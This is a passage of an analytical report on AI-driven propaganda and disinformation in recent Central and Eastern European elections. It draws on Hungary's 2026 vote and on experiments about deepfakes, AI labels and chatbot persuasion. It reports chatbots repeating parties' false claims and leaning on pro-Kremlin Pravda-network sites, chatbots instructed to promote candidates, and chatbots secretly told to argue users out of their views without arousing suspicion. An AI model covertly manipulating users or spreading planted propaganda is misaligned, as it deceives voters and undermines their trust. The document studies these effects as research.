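Hungarians' doubts did not always show good judgment, either. A week before the vote, news broke that explosives had been found near a gas pipeline in Serbia that carries Russian gas toward Hungary. Most undecided voters thought someone had staged it. They may have been right, but people this suspicious of their government might have dismissed a real attack too.

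### Why Fidesz lost

Tisza won 55.8 percent of the domestic list vote and 141 of the 199 seats in parliament. Political Capital's study of Fidesz's defeat lists several causes, some of which came too late to have started Tisza's rise. Tisza won 30 percent in the European elections of June 2024, three months after it formed. By June 2025, people rated Magyar a more competent potential prime minister than Orbán by 53 percent to 44, and more people expected Tisza to win than Fidesz. The advertising halt and most of the widely viewed AI videos came that autumn, and the main press reports of Russian interference came in March 2026. All three may still have affected the size of Tisza's victory.

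Magyar, the credible challenger, emerged early enough, and so did the discontent he drew on. In early 2024, news broke that the president, an Orbán ally, had pardoned a man convicted of helping to cover up child abuse. Krekó thinks this ruined the moral appeals on which Fidesz had built its campaigns. Tisza campaigned on corruption, hospitals and living standards, which voters could judge for themselves, much as Soviet citizens had checked harvest reports against what was in the shops. Ágnes Urbán, a media researcher whom Teczár interviewed alongside Krekó, now thinks that researchers somewhat overestimated propaganda's influence and that economic data predict Hungarian elections rather well. Krekó is warier of economic explanations because disinformation has often outweighed the economy in the past.

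These explanations are largely compatible. People who were unhappy with Fidesz in 2022 saw no plausible replacement, and Magyar would have had less appeal if voters had been content. He also campaigned hard. *Breaking the Spell* (2026), by the advocacy group D-Hub, credits him with visiting more than 700 towns and villages and Tisza with 2,500 local groups. Turnout was 79 percent.

The advertising halt made the campaign fairer, and Urbán says its importance is "hard to overestimate." But in 2024, before the halt, Fidesz spent more on advertising than any other party in the EU and still did worse than it had hoped. The halt probably reduced Fidesz's vote without deciding the election.

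The effect of early warnings is harder to assess. Magyar told supporters what smears to expect, and journalists and security experts described Russian plans to interfere before most voters had seen any sign of them. Urbán credits the experts with giving Hungarians "surprisingly strong immunity." This is a plausible case of prebunking, which has worked in some trials, but nobody compared Hungarians who had heard the warnings with similar people who hadn't. Magyar's followers and readers of the independent press were the most likely to hear the warnings, and many of them already opposed Orbán.

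Fatigue is the explanation most relevant to AI, because it implies that more propaganda can eventually achieve less. The share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46 percent in 2025 to 29 percent in 2026, even as Fidesz talked of little else. People may have grown tired of being frightened, or they may have noticed that after four years the war had not reached Hungary. A new threat would have failed in the first case but might have worked in the second. Krekó points out that Fidesz had no new threat to offer in 2026, so the election did not test this.

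### Could the videos have worked anyway?

The election result can't show what effect the AI videos had, because no group of Hungarians went through the same campaign without them. The videos might have gained Fidesz 3 points, in which case it would have received about 33 percent without them, or lost it 3 points, in which case it would have received about 39. Fidesz would still have lost in either case, and the published result is consistent with both. Political Capital argues that a vote of 36 percent suggests the campaign had a significant impact, but Fidesz had millions of loyal voters long before it used AI, so its vote share doesn't show that either.

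Governments may also turn to extreme material because they are losing. Konrad Bleyer-Simon, a researcher at the European University Institute, told Desmarais that Fidesz's methods became more extreme because the party feared defeat. If that is common, governments that use AI heavily will tend to lose even where the AI content wins them some votes.

"Not Our War" and a similar page aimed their advertisements at a single constituency near Budapest, where the justice minister was running. Four of the videos got between 182,000 and 210,000 plays each, in a constituency with about 76,000 eligible voters. To estimate the effect, researchers could compare the change in Fidesz's vote there with the change in neighboring constituencies. But one constituency provides very little evidence, especially when its candidate is a government minister.

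Fidesz may also have used its tools badly. In *Orbán’s Propaganda Machine Lost Because Fidesz Believed Its Own Story*, Demeny and Krekó (2026) argue that the party's leaders couldn't see Tisza's appeal or correct their course because they trusted their own media system. A party with honest pollsters might have dropped the war theme months earlier and got more out of the same technology.

### Slovakia, Romania and Moldova

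Two days before Slovakia's election of September 30, 2023, a fake audio recording began to spread on Facebook and TikTok. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of Progressive Slovakia, seemed to be discussing with a journalist how to buy votes from the Roma minority. Slovak law restricts campaigning in the last 48 hours before an election, which made it harder for parties and the media to respond. Robert Fico's party, Smer, led two late polls by 0.5 and 1.5 points and won by about 5. Demény and colleagues take the gap between the polls and the result as a sign of the recording's impact.

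Polls are too imprecise to show whether the recording changed the vote. When two parties each have about 20 percent in a survey of 1,000 people, the margin of error on the gap between them is about 4 points. Exit polls also put Progressive Slovakia ahead, even though the people surveyed had already voted and had two days to hear the recording, so pollsters had probably underestimated Smer for some other reason.

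Romania's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election in December 2024 after Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who declared no campaign spending, won the first round with 23 percent of the vote. The main evidence concerned TikTok. Intelligence documents described thousands of coordinated accounts and paid influencers promoting him, and TikTok's recommendation system carried the videos much further. Commentators often cite the election as a case of AI manipulation, but none of this required AI. Some of the promotion was also domestic, since Romanian journalists later reported that a governing party had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping him.

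The authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun. Another far-right candidate, George Simion, won its first round with 41 percent, then lost the runoff to Nicușor Dan, the mayor of Bucharest. Georgescu and Simion had together received about 37 percent in the annulled 2024 vote. TikTok may have determined which far-right candidate came first in that vote, but it probably didn't create most of the demand for a far-right candidate.

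In Moldova, the governing pro-European party kept its majority in September 2025 despite an extensive Russian effort to unseat it. Yulianna Volkova, editor of the Moldovan outlet NordNews, said a colleague spent five months undercover in one network, run through an organization that the fugitive oligarch Ilan Shor controls. Russian instructors taught recruits, some only 16, how to choose a target audience and manipulate public opinion. They also taught them to buy vodka, hand it out and show people how to vote.

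Transitions' *Infowar threat to upcoming European elections* reports that foreign campaigns increasingly used AI in 2025. AI can write or translate posts for a network like Shor's, but the network also needs money and people willing to knock on doors. Moldova's result, like Hungary's, is weak evidence of public resilience, because Moldova's government could have won whether or not Russia influenced many voters.

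### Russian or homegrown?

Fact-checkers in the region think the danger from Russia can distract from domestic disinformation. In an October 2026 Reuters Institute article, fact-checkers from Romania, Bulgaria, Czechia, Moldova and Hungary advise colleagues to keep watching foreign operations but concentrate on domestic actors, who often produce the most viral and damaging disinformation.

Szilárd Teczár of Lakmusz estimated that at least 90 percent of the disinformation in Hungary's election campaign was domestic. One Russian group, Storm-1516, set up fake news sites to link Tisza politicians to crimes, but its stories reached at most about 100,000 Facebook users. Another Russian operation posted its fake videos in English on X, which few Hungarians use to follow politics.

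Some evidence points the other way. Reuters' *Coordinated Telegram posts push pro-Orban narratives on eve of Hungary vote* (2026) describes an analysis that found Russians and people linked to Russia produced a significant share of the pro-Orbán material on Telegram. That finding does not show how many Hungarian voters read the material. But fact-checkers can count only the operations they recognize as Russian, so the foreign share may be somewhat larger than it looks.

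Foreign and domestic disinformation also overlap. The Carnegie Endowment's *Russian Interference* (2025) stresses that Moscow often works through agents inside the target country. It may hardly need them in Bulgaria. Gloria Trifonova, a researcher in Sofia quoted by Pivtorak and colleagues, says local actors there spread the Kremlin's narratives on their own, so big foreign operations are unnecessary.

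Election results may be the wrong measure of Russian influence efforts. Botond Feledy, a foreign policy expert whom EDMO quotes, thinks people overestimate how much these efforts affect any one election and underestimate how much years of them divide a society.

### Chatbots that got the election wrong

Hungarians could also get bad information by asking for it. A few days before the vote, Lakmusz put questions to four chatbots that contained the parties' inaccurate claims. One asked whom to vote for to stop Brussels from taking away pensioners' extra monthly payments. Lakmusz's *Before and after the Hungarian elections* reports how many answers repeated the errors:

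| | Fidesz's claims | Tisza's claims |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | None | 1 |
| Copilot | None | 5 |
| Gemini | Half | 1 |
| Grok | 5 of 8 | 1 |

These numbers are too small to rank the chatbots, but the errors didn't all favor one party. The chatbots failed to correct the person asking, but nobody had told them to promote a candidate, unlike in the Polish experiment.

The Civil Liberties Union for Europe invented five voters, based their views on the parties' positions, and asked the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini several times which party suited each one. Rónay (2026) reports in *Orbán Viktor felé terelte a magyarokat a mesterséges intelligencia* that both chatbots recognized a typical Fidesz voter fairly easily but often sent Tisza-minded voters to smaller parties, some of which no longer had a national list. Marton (2026) reports in *Ga ChatGPT valgvinnerens politikk* that ChatGPT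 named Tisza in only one of ten attempts for a voter who shared all of Tisza's positions.

This probably happened because Tisza was new and the chatbots relied on older material. Such errors can mislead voters without anyone intending it, and they put new parties at a disadvantage everywhere. Tisza won easily, so the bad advice can't have mattered much in Hungary, but nobody knows how many people asked the chatbots for advice.

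Propagandists can also plant false claims where chatbots will find them. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. Nordic fact-checkers found that ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot sometimes relied on these sites, according to EDMO's *A dystopian electoral campaign will be over soon in Hungary*. Someone reading the sites directly might suspect that they share a source, but may not notice this when a chatbot repeats their claims in a single confident answer.

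## What does this experience predict for societies new to mass manipulation?

The post-communist experience predicts that exposure to manipulation alone won't make people immune to it, and that many will become more suspicious without getting better at judging what is true. Recent experiments in Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States mostly fit that prediction, but so far they don't support the bleaker idea that people will give up on the news. The region's experience is a poorer guide to how many people AI will persuade, because communist propaganda worked under very different conditions.

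### How far the analogy holds

The argument from the region's past to everyone else's future has four premises:

1. People in post-communist countries faced mass manipulation for decades.
2. It did not clearly improve their discernment, and it made some of them more distrustful.
3. AI-scale manipulation affects people in much the same way as the older kind.
4. People elsewhere will respond much as people in the region did.

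The region's long exposure to manipulation is well established, but its effects are less certain. No test has found better discernment there, though nobody has made the well-matched comparison that could rule out a modest advantage. Some of the region's distrust dates back to communist rule, and the best evidence traces it to informers and labor camps, so a country that experiences mass manipulation without a secret police may escape part of that distrust.

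The likeness between AI and a party newspaper is the weakest link:

| | Communist-era propaganda | AI-scale manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker | One known official voice | Many voices, often under invented names |
| Supply | Censors kept rival accounts scarce | Rival accounts are in excess |
| Message | The same slogans for everyone | Conversation can fit each person |
| Duration | Four to seven decades | A few years so far |
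| Correction | Slow and sometimes dangerous | The same technology can inform and correct |

Some of these contrasts are less sharp than they look. Tailoring added little to the chatbots' effect on Polish voters. Russia in the 2010s already had bots, paid commenters and many outlets under common control, so it is probably a better guide to the AI era than the Soviet Union of 1975. Russian propagandists have also started using AI. *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study of a Russian-backed website that published much more with AI's help and remained just as credible and persuasive.

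The number of voices people can't identify probably matters most. A Soviet reader who distrusted *Pravda* knew which source to doubt, but someone reading a feed that mixes human and AI writing has no obvious target for suspicion. Research reviewed in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) suggests that people rate AI-written text lower when they believe they are reading a mix of AI and human writing, which the review calls the "Replicant Effect."

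People in different countries seem to judge news in fairly similar ways, so the last premise is reasonable as far as psychology goes. Their institutions differ much more. A Dane who doubts a video can check it against an independent public broadcaster, whereas a Soviet citizen needed a shortwave radio to hear one.

The safest prediction to draw from the region's experience is that exposure to manipulation will not make people immune to it. The differences between the two settings strengthen this prediction, because if decades of practice judging one familiar source gave people no measurable advantage, a few years of practice on thousands of unfamiliar ones should not do better. The prediction could still be wrong, because fact-checks can now appear within hours, and people who get prompt feedback do sometimes improve.

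### Would the old defenses still work?

When people knew who was behind a newspaper, they knew from experience how much to discount what it said. They can still do this when a known outlet publishes under its own name, but they have no such experience with an invented name. Even a true credit may make little difference. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, showed 2,870 British adults a real article with either the original news agency photograph or a closely matched AI image. Of those who saw the real photograph without a credit, 47 percent later said AI had made it, compared with 46 percent for the unlabeled AI image, so people could hardly tell the two apart. Adding the agency's credit to the real photograph lowered its figure only to 43 percent.

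A better habit might be to treat an anonymous claim as unconfirmed until someone who would suffer for being wrong vouches for it. This is strict only toward sources that have not earned trust.

Recognizing stock phrases should help readers much less against AI than it did against party newspapers, which repeated the same formulas for years. An AI system can reword one message a thousand times. Readers can't rely on a general "AI style" either. *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) cites six experiments in which more than 4,600 people could not reliably tell AI-written personal profiles from human ones. It also describes an earlier experiment in which people trusted Airbnb hosts less when a label said the hosts had used an AI writing assistant, though humans had written every profile.

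Themes are harder to disguise than wording, since a campaign that wants voters to fear war has to keep mentioning war. But it would be unwise to count on people recognizing manipulation by its themes, because Russians who took headline quizzes showed no particular skill at spotting those of their own state media.

Friends are still useful sources on what they have seen themselves. A neighbor who works at the hospital knows whether it has closed. For distant events, friends mostly pass on what they found online, much as Soviet neighbors passed on what they heard on the BBC. Private chatbot conversations are harder to discuss than Soviet slogans, which everyone in a workplace had heard and could joke about, because only one person has seen each conversation. Friends who compared their conversations might notice that the chatbot had argued opposite positions to different people, or had argued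 for the same candidate every time.

Seeking out forbidden sources is the defense that will probably transfer worst in its original form. Soviet listeners could infer from jamming that the authorities feared a station, which gave them a reason to tune in. Where almost nothing is forbidden, people can't use censorship to identify independent sources, and a propagandist can easily pose as the voice that "they" don't want anyone to hear. The BBC was valuable because the Soviet government didn't control it and because it had a reputation to lose. Many countries have outlets like that at home, so people who still want such a source can reach one more easily than Soviet listeners could.

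### Predictions that could fail

The region's experience suggests five predictions, and each could turn out to be wrong:

| Prediction | It would be wrong if |
|---|---|
| Suspicion rises faster than discernment | d′ rises and c hardly changes |
| True news loses credibility too | People doubt only false items |
| People still accept claims that suit their side | Supporters and critics judge the same items alike |
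| Some people stop following the news | Those who see more AI-made content follow it as much as before |
| Trusted institutions matter more than past exposure | Estonians and Bulgarians respond alike, despite their different media |

If one of these predictions came true, that would not prove the analogy right. For example, people everywhere were already slightly too doubtful of news before AI-made content was common, so excess doubt today is weak evidence for the analogy. Experiments that change what people know about AI and then measure their judgment are more informative.

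### Suspicion without skill

In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 897 Canadians in November 2023. Some watched a two-minute video on how to make political disinformation with ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. Others watched one about AI art, and the rest saw no video. Everyone then judged eight news items, four real and four AI-made. Many of those who saw the disinformation video said that it scared them and that they no longer knew what to believe.

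The disinformation video made people more likely to call both real and fake news items fake, by about as much as a rise from 52 to 56 percent. Viewers and people who saw no video barely differed in their ability to tell real from fake (d′ of 0.14 and 0.12). Viewers had a stricter response bias (c of 0.22 against 0.07), but eight items are too few to measure anyone's cutoff well, and that difference could be chance. The video gave no advice on spotting fakes and was more like the warnings people get from the news than a course.

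In *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic*, 1,800 people judged political images from social media, half of which were AI-made. They called 59 percent of the images AI-made, and were right about 82 percent of the AI images but only 64 percent of the authentic photographs. They could tell the two apart (d′ of about 1.3) but were too ready to call images AI-made (c of about 0.3).

That doubt would be harmful where fakes are rarer. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 political images a person sees are AI-made, and the person judges them as these participants did. They would wrongly accept 9 fakes and wrongly reject 341 real photographs. People might become less suspicious if they saw fewer fakes, but constant warnings about AI would work against that.

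True content does not always lose credibility, however. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users twelve posts, six with real photographs and six with AI-made or AI-altered images. For two-thirds of the users, three of the six AI images carried a warning label. The labels reduced belief that those images showed real events by 0.27 standard deviations, while belief in the unlabeled images rose by about a fifth as much. The labels seem to have shown users which images to doubt, guidance they lack in a mixed feed without labels. But the unlabeled images included three fakes, so a platform that misses many fakes would be lending them credibility.

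AI labels also show how content was made, not whether it is true. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that people in a representative British sample rated content as less accurate when it carried an AI label, but that the labels had few broader consequences. If honest writers label their AI-assisted work and propagandists don't, readers will doubt the honest writers instead of the propagandists.

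### The liar's dividend

Public awareness of fakes might also help dishonest politicians dismiss real evidence against them. In 2017 Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, responded to images of police violence in Catalonia by talking about "fake photos." The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit liars get from such claims the "liar's dividend."

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians benefit from dismissing real scandals as fake, in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Participants learned of a real scandal over something offensive a politician had said. Some then read a statement from the politician dismissing the story as fake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents.

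Both versions of the false denial raised support for the politician when the scandal was reported in writing, by 0.17 and 0.21 standard deviations compared with saying nothing. In the first experiment, 44 percent of those who read no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who read a false denial. Dismissing the story also worked better than apologizing.

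It is less clear whether awareness of fake news produced this benefit, because a plain denial that didn't mention misinformation worked about as well or only slightly worse. Some of the benefit may come from denial itself, which politicians could use long before deepfakes. The effect on belief also varied across experiments. Belief that the politician had made the remark fell from 44 percent to about 35 percent in the one experiment that used a direct question. The earlier experiments, which used a vaguer question, showed no clear change.

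The false claims did not reduce general trust in the media. Zavadskaya and Alyukov found the same in Russia, so people with and without a communist past responded alike. Neither team tested what hundreds of such accusations would do.

Video was the main protection. When participants watched the politician make the remark, calling the video a deepfake mostly failed. Only in November 2022 did blaming opponents raise support, by 0.14 standard deviations. By then only 8 percent of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22 percent in February 2021. One success in four attempts may be due to chance or to partisan feeling just after an election, but it is also consistent with people starting to doubt video.

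All of this predates convincing AI video that anyone can make. Repeating the experiment now would be one of the most useful tests. If politicians still gain nothing by dismissing genuine footage as fake, optimists will have good evidence that people keep believing strong proof even when fakes are common. If politicians do gain, even careful voters will find it harder to hold anyone to account. Fact-checkers could still help, because Schiff and colleagues found in another experiment that a fact-check can eliminate the politician's gain.

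### Does loyalty still decide?

Political loyalty affects how people judge evidence in the age of AI, as it did with Russian headlines. Participants in *Detecting Synthetic, Doubting Authentic* often dismissed authentic photographs that clashed with their party's views. The possibility that a picture is AI-generated gives them a respectable reason to reject it, where before they would have had to say they didn't believe their own eyes.

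Loyalty did not fully determine how people responded. When politicians blamed their opponents for a fake story, support rose by 0.28 standard deviations in their own party and by 0.17 in the other. The chatbots in Poland and Canada also moved people who had opposed the candidate the chatbots promoted. Broadcast propaganda rarely persuaded opponents, perhaps because a broadcaster can't answer a skeptical listener's objections. The prediction about loyalty therefore looks sound for how people judge what is real or fake, but doubtful for how they respond to a well-argued conversation.

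### Do people give up on the news?

If they do, news avoidance in the Nordic countries should rise toward Bulgaria's level, and the people who notice the most AI-made content should be the first to avoid the news.

The best experiment so far suggests the opposite. *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a respected Munich newspaper. In February and March 2025, 17,199 of its readers took a short quiz. A random half had to say which images AI had generated, and the rest had to say where real photographs had been taken. Readers got 28 percent of the AI questions right, barely more than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers.

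This humbling experience raised their concern about misinformation by about 0.3 standard deviations and slightly lowered their trust in every outlet in the survey, from TikTok to the Süddeutsche Zeitung itself. Yet they visited the newspaper's pages 2.5 percent more often over the next three days, and about a third fewer of them canceled their subscriptions over five months.

People can sensibly trust a newspaper less and read it more. Suppose a reader thinks 80 percent of a newspaper's stories and 60 percent of the posts in a social media feed are accurate. After learning how good AI fakes are, the reader lowers these figures to 75 and 40 percent. Trust in the newspaper has fallen, but its lead over the feed has grown from 20 points to 35. Campante and colleagues explain their result with a model of this kind. This explanation holds only if the newspaper can keep most fakes out, so that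 AI damages it less than it damages its rivals.

These readers were unusually loyal. About 94 percent subscribed, and the comparison group rated its trust in the newspaper at 2.9 out of 3. The extra visits came from heavy readers, while light readers showed no change. People who trust no outlet have no trusted source to turn to, much like Soviet citizens without foreign radio. A follow-up survey in February 2026 also found no lasting rise in concern.

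The British experiment with the news photograph found no general retreat either. About 37 percent of people who saw the uncredited real photograph signed up for the outlet's newsletter, compared with 37 to 39 percent in the other groups. But people who thought the image was AI-made were about 10 points less likely to sign up, even when it was a real photograph. That belief may not have caused the difference, because Adena and colleagues asked about the image only after people had decided about the newsletter, and people who disliked the outlet may have been more willing to call its photograph fake.

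A larger German trial, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption*, tested the same idea on about 150,000 subscribers in September 2025. But more German data can't show whether present institutions matter more than the past. To test that, researchers could run the quiz with newspapers in Estonia and Bulgaria. If Estonians turned to the outlets they know and Bulgarians turned away from all outlets, present institutions would be the likelier explanation, because both countries have a communist past.

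### The optimistic case

AI may be much less persuasive outside the laboratory. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot for whatever they liked. After four weeks, researchers secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever they could do so without arousing suspicion. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation on the subject. The secret campaign would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 51st, and the open conversation would move them to the 64th.

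The chatbots had few chances to persuade because people seldom talked about anything related to basic income. This is an important difference from state radio, which chose the subject for its listeners. A company that wanted a bigger effect would have to persuade openly, where users and regulators could see it.

The effects also fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that about 14 percent of AI's effect remained when participants were contacted again in September 2026, while the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a fundraising experiment, neither AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

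The fading of an effect is less reassuring just before an election, when it needs to last only a few days. The secret experiment also tested one chatbot at a time, not hundreds of accounts making the same claim, which could convince even people who trust each account very little. A trial could test this by showing people a claim from varying numbers of seemingly separate accounts over several weeks, alongside rival messages. The optimists would be right about crowded markets if opinion hardly moved however many accounts took part, but if each additional account moved it further, the danger would come from the number of accounts.

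Communist propaganda also included nothing like an AI system that people can question at home and that argues back patiently. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory to explain why. Most then discussed it with an AI system that argued against it, and these conversations substantially reduced belief. The AI still reduced belief when the researchers told people beforehand that it would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. Only removing the facts and arguments made the AI much less effective.

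That is encouraging for distrustful societies, because it suggests people don't have to trust the messenger to learn from good evidence. Costello and colleagues think humans might do as well if they had the same evidence. But the chatbots that argued for Polish candidates also persuaded people mostly with facts, so the same method can presumably talk someone into a one-sided view. How much AI helps will depend on who gives it instructions and whether people can turn to a rival system.

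People may also come to depend on AI help. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, 67 people judged pairs of headlines and images over a month. Their accuracy rose by 21 percent while they discussed the items with an AI system. In the fourth week, they judged new items alone and did 15 percent worse than at the start, mostly because they missed more fakes. The group was small and each unaided test had only a few new items, so the decline could be partly due to chance or harder items. A longer trial could compare people who have an AI assistant with similar people who don't, and test both groups without it. Optimists would need the assisted group to do at least as well, because a worse result would mean those people were safe only while they had an honest assistant to ask.
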